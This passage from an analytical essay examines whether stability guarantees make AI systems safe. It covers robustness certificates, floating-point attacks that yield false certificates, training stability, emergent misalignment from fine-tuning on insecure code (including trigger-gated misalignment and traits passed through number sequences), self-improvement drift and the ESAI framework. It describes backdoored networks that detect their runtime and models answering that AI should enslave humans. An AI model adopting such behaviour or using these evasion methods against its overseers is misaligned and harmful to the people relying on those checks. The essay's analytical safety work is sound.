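This radius is called the certificate. For a margin of 0.5, it is about 0.354 when L = 1 and about 0.00000002 when L = 2²⁴, the bound from the residual network. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, the smallest possible change to a single pixel is 0.0039, almost 200,000 times larger than the second radius, so that certificate is valid but covers no image other than the original.

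A large margin guarantees little unless the Lipschitz constant L is small. Brau and colleagues plot an ordinary image classifier's margin around one photograph, and it falls from 10.2 to 0 within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz classifier has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same photograph.

Normalization also cannot create robustness just by changing the scale, because dividing the final scores by 100 divides both M and L by 100 and leaves the radius unchanged. The benefit comes from training under the constraint, which forces the network to separate the classes without becoming steep. Brau and colleagues describe loss functions that reward large margins, since a 1-Lipschitz network trained without such a loss may produce certificates close to zero. The constraint also tends to reduce accuracy.

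### Certified and wrong

The certificate's formula uses the highest score without checking whether the corresponding answer is correct. Brau and colleagues stress that the certificate shows a prediction to be stable, "not that it is *correct*". If a model is confidently wrong about an input, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. They add that certifying correctness would require knowing the correct answer when the model runs, and that no current method comes close.

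For a safety classifier, a robustness certificate can be worse than none, because it also covers wrong classifications. If a 1-Lipschitz classifier scores a request for help with poisoning a relative 0.9 for "harmless" and 0.1 for "harmful", the margin is 0.8 and the certified radius is about 0.57. The certificate then gives an attacker mathematical proof that every variation of the request within that radius will also get through.

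Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, that certified robustness doesn't yet imply security. Their central point is that a certificate gives a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input with a different predicted class. Researchers often describe it as a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, an input that someone has altered to fool the model. But if the certified input is already an adversarial example, the nearest input with a different predicted class may be the unaltered original. So we can't tell from a certificate whether an attack has already happened.

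Their example is a classifier that always gives the same answer and so is certified everywhere. They also warn that published certificates can help attackers by showing them where not to search, and that the word "guarantee" may lead people to drop other defences.

Certified robust accuracy, a standard measure, counts a test input only if the model classifies it correctly and the certificate reaches a chosen radius. Calculating it requires labelled test data. If the figure is 60%, a user with a new, unlabelled input still doesn't know whether the model has classified it correctly.

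### A certificate that could not fail

*When Certificates Fail* (Bindra, 2026), a study of brain-computer interfaces, seems to show something more alarming. It tested EEGNet, a small network that uses electrical signals from the scalp to predict which of four movements a person is imagining. Deliberately chosen disturbances of size 0.25 reduced average accuracy by 25.7 percentage points, from 59.4% on clean signals to about 34%; guessing would achieve 25%. The network's "Lipschitz-style certificate" still remained valid for all nine subjects.

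Both can be true because the "certificate" only checked that the scores had moved by no more than L times the size of the disturbance, where L was the product bound. A Lipschitz bound satisfies that inequality by definition, so if the code computed L correctly, the check passes for every network and attack, however badly the predictions fail. With L = 1,000, a disturbance of 0.25 could move the scores by 250, and the check would still pass.

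Bindra also used the formula above to calculate the share of inputs whose margin was large enough to certify the decision. That share was zero at every nonzero disturbance, so the certificate covered none of the predictions that the attack overturned. Bindra calls this result "a gap, not a contradiction" and attributes it partly to the looseness of the product bound.

The paper also describes the gap as independent of architecture, because two classical decoders lost 24.4 and 33.5 points under the same attack. These losses show that the classical decoders were fragile, but they support only half of the claim. Bindra did not treat those decoders as certified models, so there was no certificate for the losses to contradict.

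The study still shows how a certificate can be reported misleadingly. An auditor who sees "certificate valid for 9 of 9 subjects" would naturally conclude that the decisions were safe from small disturbances. Reporting the certified radius for each decision would have prevented this misunderstanding, because all the radii would have been too small to matter.

### Which changes count as small?

A certificate covers input changes that are small by one particular distance measure, but harmful changes can be large by that measure. Bindra found that removing a quarter of the EEG channels cut accuracy by 24.5 points, about as much as the attack did. An electrode coming loose is ordinary, but it can change the input by a large amount in the Euclidean norm. Cullen and colleagues note that certificates based on such norms are unlikely to cover rotating or shifting an image.

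A tiny edit to a text can also reverse its meaning. Brau and colleagues describe work by Abad Rocamora and colleagues that certifies text classifiers in edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. Edit distance is a more natural choice for text than a norm on vectors, but "Give the patient 5 mg" is one character away from "Give the patient 50 mg" and more than a dozen away from "Administer five milligrams".

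If two texts need different labels and are a distance d apart, any classifier that labels both correctly must have a certified radius below d at each of them. Suppose 5 mg is safe and 50 mg is lethal. The two instructions differ by one inserted character, so a correct classifier cannot have a certified radius of even one character at either. A radius large enough to cover a paraphrase of the safe instruction would also cover the overdose, which would prove that the classifier gives both doses the same label. Large certified radii are therefore desirable only if texts that are close together need the same label.

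### Proofs about numbers that computers don't use

The proofs so far assume exact real numbers, whereas deployed networks use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision, because single precision cannot store 2²⁴ + 1. The order of the operations can also change the result, and on parallel hardware that order may vary from run to run.

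Szász and colleagues used such differences to build networks with hidden backdoors. A network could detect the precision or order of operations in its environment and change its behaviour in response. Every verification tool they tested failed to bound what the deployed network would do, even if it analysed the exact network correctly.

Rounding can make a Lipschitz certificate false, even though these certificates usually overestimate a network's sensitivity. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier with a formally verified implementation that did its own calculations in exact arithmetic. On three normally trained image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only at radii from about 0.00000004 to 0.000002. A search at radii used in practice, from 0.141 to 0.3, found none for ordinary test images.

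The result changed when an attacker controlled the weights. Murray added one million to the bias of every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and cancelled the addition in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the change has almost no effect, and the certifier could not detect it because the Lipschitz constant doesn't depend on biases. In floating point, the huge intermediate values caused large rounding errors. The altered model was still 98.33% accurate, and the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of these, Murray found another image within the radius that the model classified differently. Similar changes to two other models produced 204 and 370 false certificates.

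A larger L would not fix this, because rounding can make the output jump by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so the network that actually runs has no Lipschitz constant. Murray instead calculates how much the floating-point scores can differ from the exact ones and requires the margin to cover that difference as well. The resulting check rejected every false certificate the searches had found, and it reduced certified robust accuracy only slightly on all but one of the image and tabular models.

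Ordinary programming errors may be a greater danger. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in the reference code for a well-known certification method. In one demonstration, the code certified a model as robust on 98.42% of a test set, but attacks within the stated radius succeeded too often for that figure to be correct.

### What certificates do deliver

If the bound is correct and the implementation is sound, a certificate rules out every attack within its radius, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Testing cannot do this, and Brau and colleagues describe a long series of defences that resisted known attacks and then failed against better ones. Even Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction will not change if an attacker cannot change the input by more than the certified radius.

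Lipschitz certificates also take little compute. Deciding exactly whether a ReLU network's prediction is robust is NP-complete, so the known exact methods can become impractically slow on large networks. Once L is known, a Lipschitz certificate requires only the margin, which a single run of the network produces. Murray's certifier takes milliseconds per input on an ordinary processor and handled a test set of 500,000 examples.

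The guarantee is most useful when a safety classifier correctly refuses a dangerous request by a wide margin. One calculation then shows that it will also refuse every variation within the radius, far more than a tester could try.

A missing certificate can also be informative. Cullen and colleagues argue that this is the only reliable, actionable information current certificates provide, since it marks a decision that a small change might overturn. Some systems add an "abstain" output to the classifier, which is selected when the margin is too small for a chosen radius. An operator could send those cases to a human reviewer. With a radius of 0.5, the poisoning request from earlier would not be sent for review, because the classifier misclassified it with a large enough margin.

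## Does stable training produce a safe model?

A certificate describes one finished network, and training determines which network that is. Training has its own stability guarantees, the best known of which limits how much the finished model can depend on any single training example.

### Replacing one example

Suppose a developer trains a model, then replaces one training example and retrains from scratch. The training method is ε-uniformly stable if the two models' losses, averaged over any randomness in training, differ by at most ε on every possible input. The loss measures the error that training tries to reduce. Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff introduced this form of algorithmic stability in 2002. In *Train faster, generalize better* (2015), Hardt, Recht and Singer applied it to stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using one randomly chosen example or small batch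 at a time.

For example, suppose the training data is 1,000 numbers between 0 and 1, the model is their average w, and the loss on a number z in the same range is (w − z)². Replacing one training number moves the average by at most 0.001 and changes the loss on any z by at most 0.002. A model that memorizes its training set is at the other extreme, with a loss of 0 on examples it has seen and 1 on all others. Removing an example raises the loss on that example from 0 to 1, so ε is 1.

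Hardt and colleagues prove that if training is ε-uniformly stable, the expected gap between the training loss and the loss on fresh data from the same distribution is at most ε. To see why, suppose we replace one training example with a fresh example z′ and retrain. The loss on z′ is a fresh-data loss for the original model, which never saw z′, and a training loss for the retrained model. Averaged over random draws, these are the expected fresh-data loss and the expected training loss. Stability ensures that they differ by at most ε, because the two training sets differ in only one example.

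To find ε for stochastic gradient descent, compare a run on each training set. Most steps use an example that both sets share. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, possibly with a flat bottom) and the steps are small enough, such a step never moves the runs apart. With probability 1/n, a step uses the replaced example and adds at most 2αL to the distance, where α is the step size and L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss with respect to the weights. Adding up the steps and multiplying by L to convert distance into loss gives

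$$\varepsilon \le \frac{2L^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t.$$

With L = 1, a step size of 0.01 and 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.2 after ten passes through the data and 0.4 after twenty. If the loss is strongly convex, with curvature at least γ everywhere, steps on shared examples bring the runs closer. The bound is then 2L²/(γn) however long training lasts. For γ = 0.1, this is 0.002.

Neural network losses usually aren't convex. For non-convex losses, Hardt and colleagues prove a bound that requires the step size at step t to be at most c/t for some constant c. The bound depends heavily on β, an upper limit on the curvature. With c = L = 1 and ten passes through the same 10,000 examples, the bound is about 0.09 for β = 1 but 4.1 for β = 10, which is too large to be useful for a loss between 0 and 1. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) extends this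 line of work to updates that carry over part of the previous step.

### Optimizers that contract

Training on a strongly convex loss is a case of contraction, and Kozachkov, Wensing and Slotine (2022), in *Generalization in Supervised Learning Through Riemannian Contraction*, show that any contracting optimizer is algorithmically stable. They treat the run with the replaced example as the original run plus a disturbance. If the update is an average over n examples and each contributes at most ξ, replacing one changes the update by at most 2ξ/n. The bound on disturbances to a contracting system then limits how far apart the two sets of weights can end up. For contraction at rate λ, the result is

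$$\varepsilon \le \chi L C e^{-\lambda t} + \frac{2\chi L\xi}{\lambda n}.$$

The first term accounts for the two runs starting up to C apart, and it shrinks as training continues. The factor χ comes from converting the proof's metric to ordinary distance, and is 1 if the proof already uses ordinary distance. With χ = L = ξ = 1, λ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the second term is 0.002, which matches the strongly convex result. Speeding up the whole training process doesn't reduce the second term, because ξ and λ grow by the same factor.

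The theorem requires one contraction rate that holds throughout the region where the weights move, although for small random batches, contraction on average is enough. The loss doesn't have to be convex, as in Kozachkov and colleagues' example of a curved valley with a single lowest point. But a contracting system has at most one equilibrium, so gradient descent on a loss with several separate minima cannot contract globally. The paper offers a local version for runs that start close enough to one minimum, inside a large enough contracting region. If distances never grow but don't reliably shrink, as in a flat-bottomed valley, the general bound grows with training time.

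Contraction also reduces the influence of the starting weights, just as it does for a starting internal state. Suppose that safety training leaves a single weight at w = 3, and a customer then fine-tunes the model to minimize the error w² with a step size of 0.25. Each update halves w, so after ten updates it is about 0.003. If fine-tuning contracts globally and lasts long enough, the final weights depend on the fine-tuning data and loss and retain almost nothing from the earlier safety training.

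Katende (2025), in *A Learning Stability Profile for Finite-Dimensional Learning Dynamics*, puts several kinds of stability into one notation. The profile treats the weights and the representations in every layer as a single state. It records how strongly a small change in the input affects the representations, how strongly the initial weights affect later weights, and how strongly a disturbance to one update affects everything after it. The main theorem uses a Lyapunov energy, which here is a measure of the size of a small disturbance. Suppose the energy always lies between m and M times the squared size, and each step reduces it by at least g times the squared size. After t steps, the disturbance is then at most

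$$\sqrt{\frac{M}{m}}\left(1-\frac{g}{M}\right)^{t/2}$$

times its original size. With m = 1, M = 4 and g = 1, this is about 0.11 after 20 steps.

Katende explicitly limits what the theorem shows. It gives a sufficient condition for stability, but Katende does not claim that every stable learning system has such an energy. A bounded profile also doesn't automatically imply a generalization bound. Katende claims no sharp bounds for arbitrary adaptive optimizers, which adjust the step size for each weight, or for data whose distribution changes over time. The exclusion of adaptive optimizers matters a good deal in practice because developers usually train language models with them.

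### The loss and the data

Even if all of these conditions hold, the guarantee concerns only the loss that the developer chose. Suppose two developers train linear harm classifiers on the same 10,000 requests, but one has accidentally swapped the labels "harmful" and "harmless". If both start with all weights at zero and use a standard symmetric loss, the weights of one classifier are the negatives of the other's, and both runs have the same ε. The classifier trained on swapped labels blocks requests for recipes and approves requests for help poisoning someone. The theorem still guarantees that its loss, calculated with the swapped labels, will be about as low on new requests as it was in training.

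A more realistic case is a medical chatbot trained on user ratings. If users prefer confident answers to correct ones, stable training helps the model generalize that preference to new patients. A low ε is therefore desirable only if the training objective is good.

The theorem also concerns average loss, which can be low even if a model occasionally gives disastrous answers. If a model gives a disastrous answer to one request in 10,000, and each such answer has a loss of 1, these answers add only 0.0001 to the average. The theorem also applies only when the fresh data come from the same distribution as the training data, whereas an attacker looks for inputs that training did not cover.

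Uniform stability gives some protection against poisoned data, because its definition covers every possible input. With ε = 0.002, one malicious training example can change the expected loss on any input by at most 0.002, and ten can change it by at most 0.02. With 500, the limit is 1, the full range of a loss between 0 and 1, so the guarantee offers no protection. The strongly convex bound shrinks like 1/n, so collecting more data helps against a fixed number of malicious examples. It doesn't help if an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, because the number of malicious examples then grows in proportion to n.

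### How real training behaves

Actual training often violates the assumptions behind these theorems. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) measured a network's sharpness during gradient descent. Sharpness is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. If the curvature is a and the step size is η, each update multiplies the error by 1 − ηa, so the error grows when a exceeds 2/η. For example, the earlier loss (w − 3)² has curvature 2, so a step size of 1.1 multiplies the error by −1.2, and every update overshoots by more than the last.

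Training can succeed without staying below this threshold. Cohen and colleagues found that sharpness tends to rise until it reaches 2/η and then hovers at or just above it. The loss goes up and down from step to step but falls over longer periods. They observed this in many image classifiers and in a small transformer. For one image classifier, keeping the sharpness below the threshold throughout training would have taken at least 16,622 updates, while training with a larger step size took 329.

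Where the sharpness is above the threshold, an update pushes nearby weights apart in the sharpest direction, so it does not contract ordinary distance. The step size also violates the condition in the convex theorem. These measurements are for updates that use the whole training set. With small random batches, the sharpness doesn't settle at a predictable value, although larger steps still lead to flatter regions. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) constructed a simple function with the same behaviour and proved why training on it ends with a sharpness close to 2/η, in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*. Training can therefore work well even when the conditions of the classical proofs don't hold.

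*The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether two runs come together. The researchers copied a small image classifier, slightly changed the copy's weights, and trained both on the same data in the same order. Changing a single weight at the start was enough to send the two runs to separate low-loss regions, with higher loss on the straight line between them. The effect was much weaker when they made the change just 0.5% of the way through training, and by the halfway point only very large changes mattered. Unlike in a simple unstable system, the distance between the runs did not grow exponentially.

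The networks' weights diverged, which would not happen with a contracting optimizer, but the networks still reached similar accuracy. Diverging weights therefore don't necessarily mean a worse model, though because of them a safety audit of one training run may not apply to a rerun. Fine-tuning was generally more stable than training from scratch, but on some language tasks, longer pre-training made the model less stable during fine-tuning.

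### Narrow training, broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour far outside the training data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026, first released in February 2025), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained security flaws and no comment or explanation. They then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and used another copy of GPT-4o to score the answers for harm. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, including some that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. With GPT-4.1, the rate rose to about 50%. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

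Three controls help narrow down the cause. Models did not become broadly misaligned when they were fine-tuned on secure code, on examples of complying with harmful requests, or on the same insecure code with prompts that explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching. Because the code was the same in the last control, Betley and colleagues suggest that the misalignment depends on the apparent intent behind the answers.

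By the standard of algorithmic stability, this fine-tuning went well. The model wrote insecure code on more than 80% of held-out coding tasks, so it had generalized what it learned. The harm appeared on questions from a different distribution, which the generalization theorem doesn't cover. Stability also limits how much the loss can change on any input, but the secure and insecure datasets differ in all 6,000 answers, so that limit grows to 6,000ε. Substituting the strongly convex bound of 2L²/(γn) for ε gives 2L²/γ, which is 20 for the values used above and doesn't shrink as the dataset grows.

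Stopping early doesn't look like an easy solution. Betley and colleagues tested an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, every ten steps during fine-tuning. After about 40 steps, models trained on insecure code began to show more misalignment than those trained on secure code. Performance on the coding task had started to diverge earlier but kept improving afterwards, so there was no obvious point at which the model had learned the task without becoming misaligned. The misalignment can also be hard to detect. Models showed it more often when asked to answer as Python code, and some fine-tuned models showed it only when the prompt contained a particular trigger.

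Later studies suggest that insecure code is one of many possible causes of misalignment. Betley and colleagues report that other researchers reached misalignment rates of up to 40% by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a misaligned GPT-4.1 generated sequences of numbers. The researchers removed every sequence containing one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but training on the remaining sequences could still make a model misaligned, so filtering out visibly bad examples is not enough to prevent misalignment.

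One explanation is that a few internal features drive many kinds of bad behaviour, so strengthening them for one task affects others. Betley and colleagues cite work that found a "toxic persona" feature. Training on insecure code strengthens this feature, and unrelated questions then activate it. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) similarly attributes the effect to erosion of the internal structures that define alignment. In one follow-up, the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure, and further training on a smaller number of harmless examples substantially reduced it.

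### Drift over cycles of self-improvement

If one round of fine-tuning can do this, many rounds of self-improvement might do worse. *SAHOO* models the expected drift Δ after c cycles with the recurrence

$$\Delta_{c+1} \approx L\,\Delta_c + L\mu,$$

where μ is the average gain in quality per cycle and L is a constant that relates changes in quality to drift. If L is below 1, drift converges to Lμ/(1 − L). For μ = 0.1, the limit is 0.1 when L = 0.5 and 1.9 when L = 0.95. But the paper defines drift on a scale from 0 to 1, so a limit of 1.9 is impossible. Starting from zero, the recurrence passes 1 on the fifteenth cycle, and by then it can no longer describe the system.

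The contraction in this equation is an assumption. *SAHOO* first assumes that each cycle changes drift by at most L times the change in quality. With L = 0.5 and steady gains of μ = 0.1, drift could grow by 0.05 per cycle and reach 1 after 20 cycles. The recurrence keeps drift at or below 0.1 because it also multiplies the existing drift by L, which doesn't follow from the first assumption. The paper presents the recurrence as an approximation and gives no measurement of L.

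A rough calculation from the paper's averages counts against the recurrence. Quality rose by 0.088 over about nine cycles, or 0.01 per cycle. For drift to settle near the measured average of 0.335, L would have to be about 0.97. Drift would then take more than 20 cycles to get halfway to that level, but the measured drift levelled off within three to five cycles.

The experiments used Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on 189 tasks in coding, mathematics and truthfulness, with up to 20 cycles per task. In each cycle, the software evaluated the model's answer and prompted it to write a better one. The paper describes no change to the weights, so the experiments involved repeated revision rather than training. Quality rose by 18.3% in coding, 16.8% in mathematics and 3.8% in truthfulness. The paper gives the share of tasks that converged as 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another.

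*SAHOO* measures drift with an index that compares each answer with the original model's answer. The index gives differences in meaning a weight of 0.38, shifts in the overall distribution of answers 0.29, formatting 0.21 and vocabulary 0.12. None of these measures harm. Reformatting a safe answer as a list can raise the index more than changing a dose from 5 mg to 50 mg. *SAHOO* acknowledges that if the original model is misaligned, the index measures distance from a misaligned starting point.

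Average drift stayed below the alarm threshold of 0.44 in all three areas. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the software stopped any task whose drift crossed the threshold, and the researchers ran no comparison without safeguards. On the truthfulness tasks, average drift was 0.354, but separate checks still found 170 violations of the rules for answers, including 91 fabrications.

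## Does a bounded representation of harm keep harm bounded?

In the *SAHOO* experiments, the drift index stayed below its alarm threshold on average while the model fabricated answers, because the index did not measure harm. An obvious remedy is to give a system an internal measure of harm and prove that this measure stays bounded. Rathva and colleagues proposed such a design, called Embedded Safety-Aligned Intelligence (ESAI), in December 2025. They reported no experiments and describe ESAI as a conceptual framework, not a validated algorithm.

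### The design

ESAI is meant for multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents share an environment. Each agent i carries an embedding E, a vector of perhaps 32 numbers. Its length ‖E‖ is supposed to indicate how much harm the agent is about to do to others. At every step, the embedding changes by the rule

$$E_i^{\text{new}} = \gamma_E E_i + g(z_i, a_i, r_i) - \alpha \sum_j L_{ij} E_j.$$

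The first term keeps a fraction γ_E of the old embedding, which is 0.9 in the suggested settings. The second term is an update that a neural network g calculates from the agent's observation z, action a and reward r. The third term moves each agent's embedding towards those of its neighbours with strength α, using a graph Laplacian L, a matrix that compares each agent's value with its neighbours' values. For example, suppose an agent's embedding is the single number 2, its neighbours average 4 and α is 0.05. The first term is then 1.8 and the third is 0.1, so the new embedding is 1.9 plus the output of g.

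The embedding, E, influences behaviour in two ways. While the agent acts, E sets the weights on the different parts of its observation, so a high value might direct attention to a potential victim. During training, a penalty also reduces the agent's reward. To compute it, a second network predicts the next embedding for each available action, and a softmin averages these predictions, giving more weight to shorter vectors. The penalty is the squared distance between the actual next embedding and this average, plus a term for the length of the neighbours' embeddings.

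Early in training, this penalty can favour harmful actions. Suppose the agent has ten actions, with accurate forecasts of 0 for one harmless action and 1 for each of nine harmful ones. The temperature controls how much extra weight the softmin gives to short forecasts. At the suggested starting temperature of 1, the average is 0.77, so the squared distance from it is 0.59 for the harmless action and 0.05 for each harmful one. Training gradually lowers the temperature, and at 0.2 the average is 0.06, which reverses the ranking. The design therefore depends on the agent unlearning whatever it picked up before the reversal.

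### The theorem and its proof

Proposition 1 in the paper states that every agent's embedding stays bounded forever if four conditions hold:

1. The network g has a Lipschitz constant of at most L_g.
2. Observations, actions and rewards have sizes of at most C_z, C_a and C_r.
3. When all its inputs are zero, g gives an output of length at most B₀.
4. The sum ρ + L_g is below 1, where ρ is the spectral norm of γ_E I − αL and I is the identity matrix.

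The proof first bounds g. Its inputs are limited and it cannot be steeper than L_g, so the length of its output is at most

$$K = L_g\,(C_z + C_a + C_r) + B_0.$$

The other two terms of the update rule multiply the embeddings by γ_E I − αL. If m is the length of the longest embedding, the proof concludes that one step gives at most ρm + K, and repeating this gives

$$m_t \le \rho^t m_0 + \frac{K}{1-\rho}.$$

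This is again the disturbance bound for contracting systems, with K as the size of the disturbance. If ρ = 0.9, L_g = 0.05, B₀ = 0 and the input limits add up to 12, then K is 0.6 and the long-run bound is 6.

The fourth condition is stronger than the proof needs. The network g does not take E as an input, so it cannot amplify the embedding, and boundedness requires only ρ < 1. If L_g is 1, then ρ + L_g is 1.9 and the condition fails, but the embedding still never exceeds 12/0.1 = 120 in the long run. L_g affects only the size of the bound. The condition would make sense if g also took E as an input, because g could then widen a gap between two embeddings by up to L_g times its size.

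For the same reason, g has no effect on contraction. Its output cancels between two copies with the same inputs, like the constant in the drug pump's rule. But g is the part of the system that would have to learn what causes harm, and the contraction proof holds even if g has learned nothing, or the opposite of what the developers wanted.

In practice, two copies with different embeddings may not receive the same inputs, because the embedding affects the agent's actions, which affect what it observes next. Suppose a one-number embedding follows E → 0.9E + 0.05z, and the agent's behaviour makes the next observation z equal to 4E, capped at ±10. Near zero, every step multiplies E by 1.1. A copy that starts at 0.01 approaches 5, and a copy that starts at −0.01 approaches −5. Both stay within the theorem's bound of 5, but they do not converge to each other.

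### Three repairs

The proof sketch also has a gap when there are several agents. It applies a spectral norm to the longest embedding, but a spectral norm limits the combined length of all the embeddings. Suppose one agent is connected to 15 others that have no other connections. With α = 0.05 and L normalized symmetrically, as in the paper's algorithm, ρ is 0.9. But if all 16 embeddings equal 1 and g contributes nothing, the central agent's embedding rises to 1.04 instead of falling to 0.9.

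The theorem holds with a larger bound if we apply the argument to the combined length. The outputs of g for N agents have a combined length of at most √N · K, so the bound becomes √N · K/(1 − ρ). For 16 agents, this is 24 instead of 6. We can also normalize L by rows, as the paper's main text describes. Each agent then mixes its own embedding with a plain average of its neighbours', and the original bound holds with ρ = γ_E, as long as α is no larger than γ_E.

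The second repair concerns the code that is supposed to enforce the limit on g. If g has two layers with ReLU between them, keeping each weight matrix W at a spectral norm of at most √L_g is enough, since the product of the two norms is then at most L_g. For this, the appendix replaces W by

$$\frac{W}{\max(\|W\|, \sqrt{L_g})}.$$

With L_g = 0.05, the target √L_g is about 0.22. A matrix with norm 3 gets divided by 3, which leaves a norm of 1. A matrix with norm 0.1 already meets the target, but the rule divides it by 0.22 and raises its norm to 0.45. The correct version of this spectral normalization is

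$$W \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{\sqrt{L_g}}{\|W\|}\right),$$

which reduces the norm of the first matrix to 0.22 and leaves the second alone. With the faulty rule, two large matrices give g a Lipschitz bound of 1 instead of 0.05, and the guaranteed limit on the embedding rises from 6 to 120. Rathva and colleagues also suggest gradient clipping as a way to meet the spectral condition. Clipping limits the size of each weight update, but many small updates can still make g as steep as you like.

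The third repair makes the result stronger. Each agent also has a memory matrix, which loses a fraction δ of its contents at every step and gains 0.001 times the product of the embedding and the observation. A second proposition requires δ to exceed 0.05 for typical values, but Rathva and colleagues choose 0.02 to get a longer memory and advise developers to watch for instability. Even at 0.02, the memory stays bounded if the embedding and observation do. If the embedding stays below 5 and the observation below 10, each step adds at most 0.001 × 50 = 0.05, so a memory that starts at zero never exceeds 0.05/0.02 = 2.5.

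### Where harm enters

The embedding does stay bounded, but the proof of Proposition 1 does not refer to harm, and the proposition would also hold for an embedding unrelated to harm. Harm appears in a separate assumption, which the proof does not use, about a signal h that the developers must supply. The assumption requires h to be defined independently of the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), to be computable from what happens at each step, and never to exceed some limit H_max. It also requires the average harm at a given embedding to be monotonically related to ‖E‖.

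In ESAI, harm per step is bounded by assumption. If the assumption is true, harm per step stays below H_max whether or not the embedding is bounded, but H_max may be far above anything we would accept.

The monotone link between the embedding and harm is very weak. Average harm could equal ‖E‖, 1,000‖E‖², or 100 + ‖E‖, which are all monotone but give harms of 6, 36,000 and 106 at the bound of 6. Without knowing the relation, we can't turn a limit on the embedding into a limit on harm. The link also concerns only averages. Suppose that embeddings of length 1 go with no harm in 99.9% of cases and a harm of 1,000 in the rest, while embeddings of length 2 always go with a harm of 2. The averages are 1 and 2, so the link holds, even though the worst case at length 1 is 500 times as bad as at length 2.

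Rathva and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They write that ESAI does not learn what counts as harm. In a remark after the proposition, titled "Boundedness Does Not Imply Alignment", they describe boundedness as necessary but not sufficient for aligned behaviour, and leave open whether agents would converge to behaviour that jointly minimizes harm.

A more basic gap is that none of the losses written out in the paper contains h. The forecasting network learns to predict the next embedding, and the penalty compares embeddings with forecasts of embeddings. Suppose that g always outputs zero and all the embeddings start at zero. They then stay at zero, the forecasts are perfect, and the penalty is zero. The separate alignment objective, which rewards short embeddings, reaches its maximum. The monotone link also holds trivially, since embeddings that are all equal cannot be in the wrong order.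 The agent is then an ordinary reward maximizer whose embedding is always zero.

Rathva and colleagues worry that the forecaster could end up predicting the agent's behaviour instead of the resulting harm. To prevent this, they calculate the forecasts with a copy of the network whose weights move 0.5% of the way toward the original's at each update. But if the original settles on predicting zero, the copy will too, because less than 1% of the initial difference in weights remains after 1,000 updates. Training the embedding to predict h would be more direct, and the framework already assumes h is available.

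### A first experiment

Two of the three researchers, Rathva and Mishra (2026), later tested the framework in *Embedded Safety-Aligned Intelligence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, using a simple environment in which an agent earns a reward of 1 for helping its neighbours and 5 for stealing. Agents trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, helped in 6.5% of their decisions. ESAI agents helped in 5% of theirs when λ, the weight of the penalty, was 0.078, in 59% when it was 0.08, and in at least 99% at every tested value from 0.085 to 10.

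In this implementation, the embedding distinguished the two actions rather than collapsing to zero. The unweighted penalty was 3.63 for stealing and about 0 for helping. But the reported threshold for λ is hard to reconcile with the penalty formula. The reward for stealing is 4 higher than for helping, so a penalty of 3.63λ should make helping more attractive only when λ exceeds about 1.1, which is 13 times that threshold. Either the penalty was much larger earlier in training, or something else in the setup caused the change.

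Rathva and Mishra ran only one or two random seeds per setting. They also acknowledge they did not compare ESAI with the simplest alternative, subtracting λh from the reward. If h is 1 for stealing and 0 for helping, any λ above 4 makes helping the better choice without an embedding. The experiment therefore can't show whether the embedding adds anything. It also doesn't test the monotone link, which no longer appears among the paper's assumptions.

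### Bounded and harmful

Some of ESAI's problems also arise in other systems. Several simple constructions show why, in any system, a bound on an internal state does not by itself imply anything about harm.

The easiest way to change the bound without changing the harm is to rescale the embedding. Suppose we divide a trained ESAI agent's starting embedding and the output of g by 100, and multiply by 100 every matrix that reads the embedding, including the one that turns it into attention weights. The attention weights stay the same, so the agent takes the same actions and does the same harm. But the bound on the embedding falls from 6 to 0.06, and L_g falls from 0.05 to 0.0005. With matching changes to the temperature and the penalty weights, the penalty during training also stays the same.

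A developer could prevent this by limiting how strongly the rest of the agent can react to the embedding. The smaller bound would then matter, but it could also leave the harm signal too weak to stop a harmful action. If ‖E‖ is at most 0.06 and the agent's output has a Lipschitz constant of 1 with respect to E, then switching from the embedding that signals the least harm to the one that signals the most changes the output by at most 0.12.

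An ESAI agent could steal at every step, whatever it observes, just as the model answers every request with the same dangerous instructions. If its embedding is also fixed at zero, its policy and g both have a Lipschitz constant of 0, all the conditions of Proposition 1 hold, and the bound on the embedding is 0.

Rathva and Mishra's experiment produced agents much like this one. Trained with Constrained Policy Optimization, a method designed to keep a cost below a limit, these agents stole in more than 99% of their decisions. Their policy entropy, which is 0 if an agent always makes the same choice, was 0.004, compared with 0.005 for the ESAI agents that always helped. Rathva and Mishra interpret low entropy as a sign of stable convergence, and both groups had converged, one to stealing and the other to helping.

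The environment can also amplify small differences in what an agent does. Suppose a truck driver's steering is off by a tiny amount, and the sway of the trailer grows by a factor of 1.2 per step. A difference of 0.01 becomes

$$0.01 \times 1.2^{50} \approx 91$$

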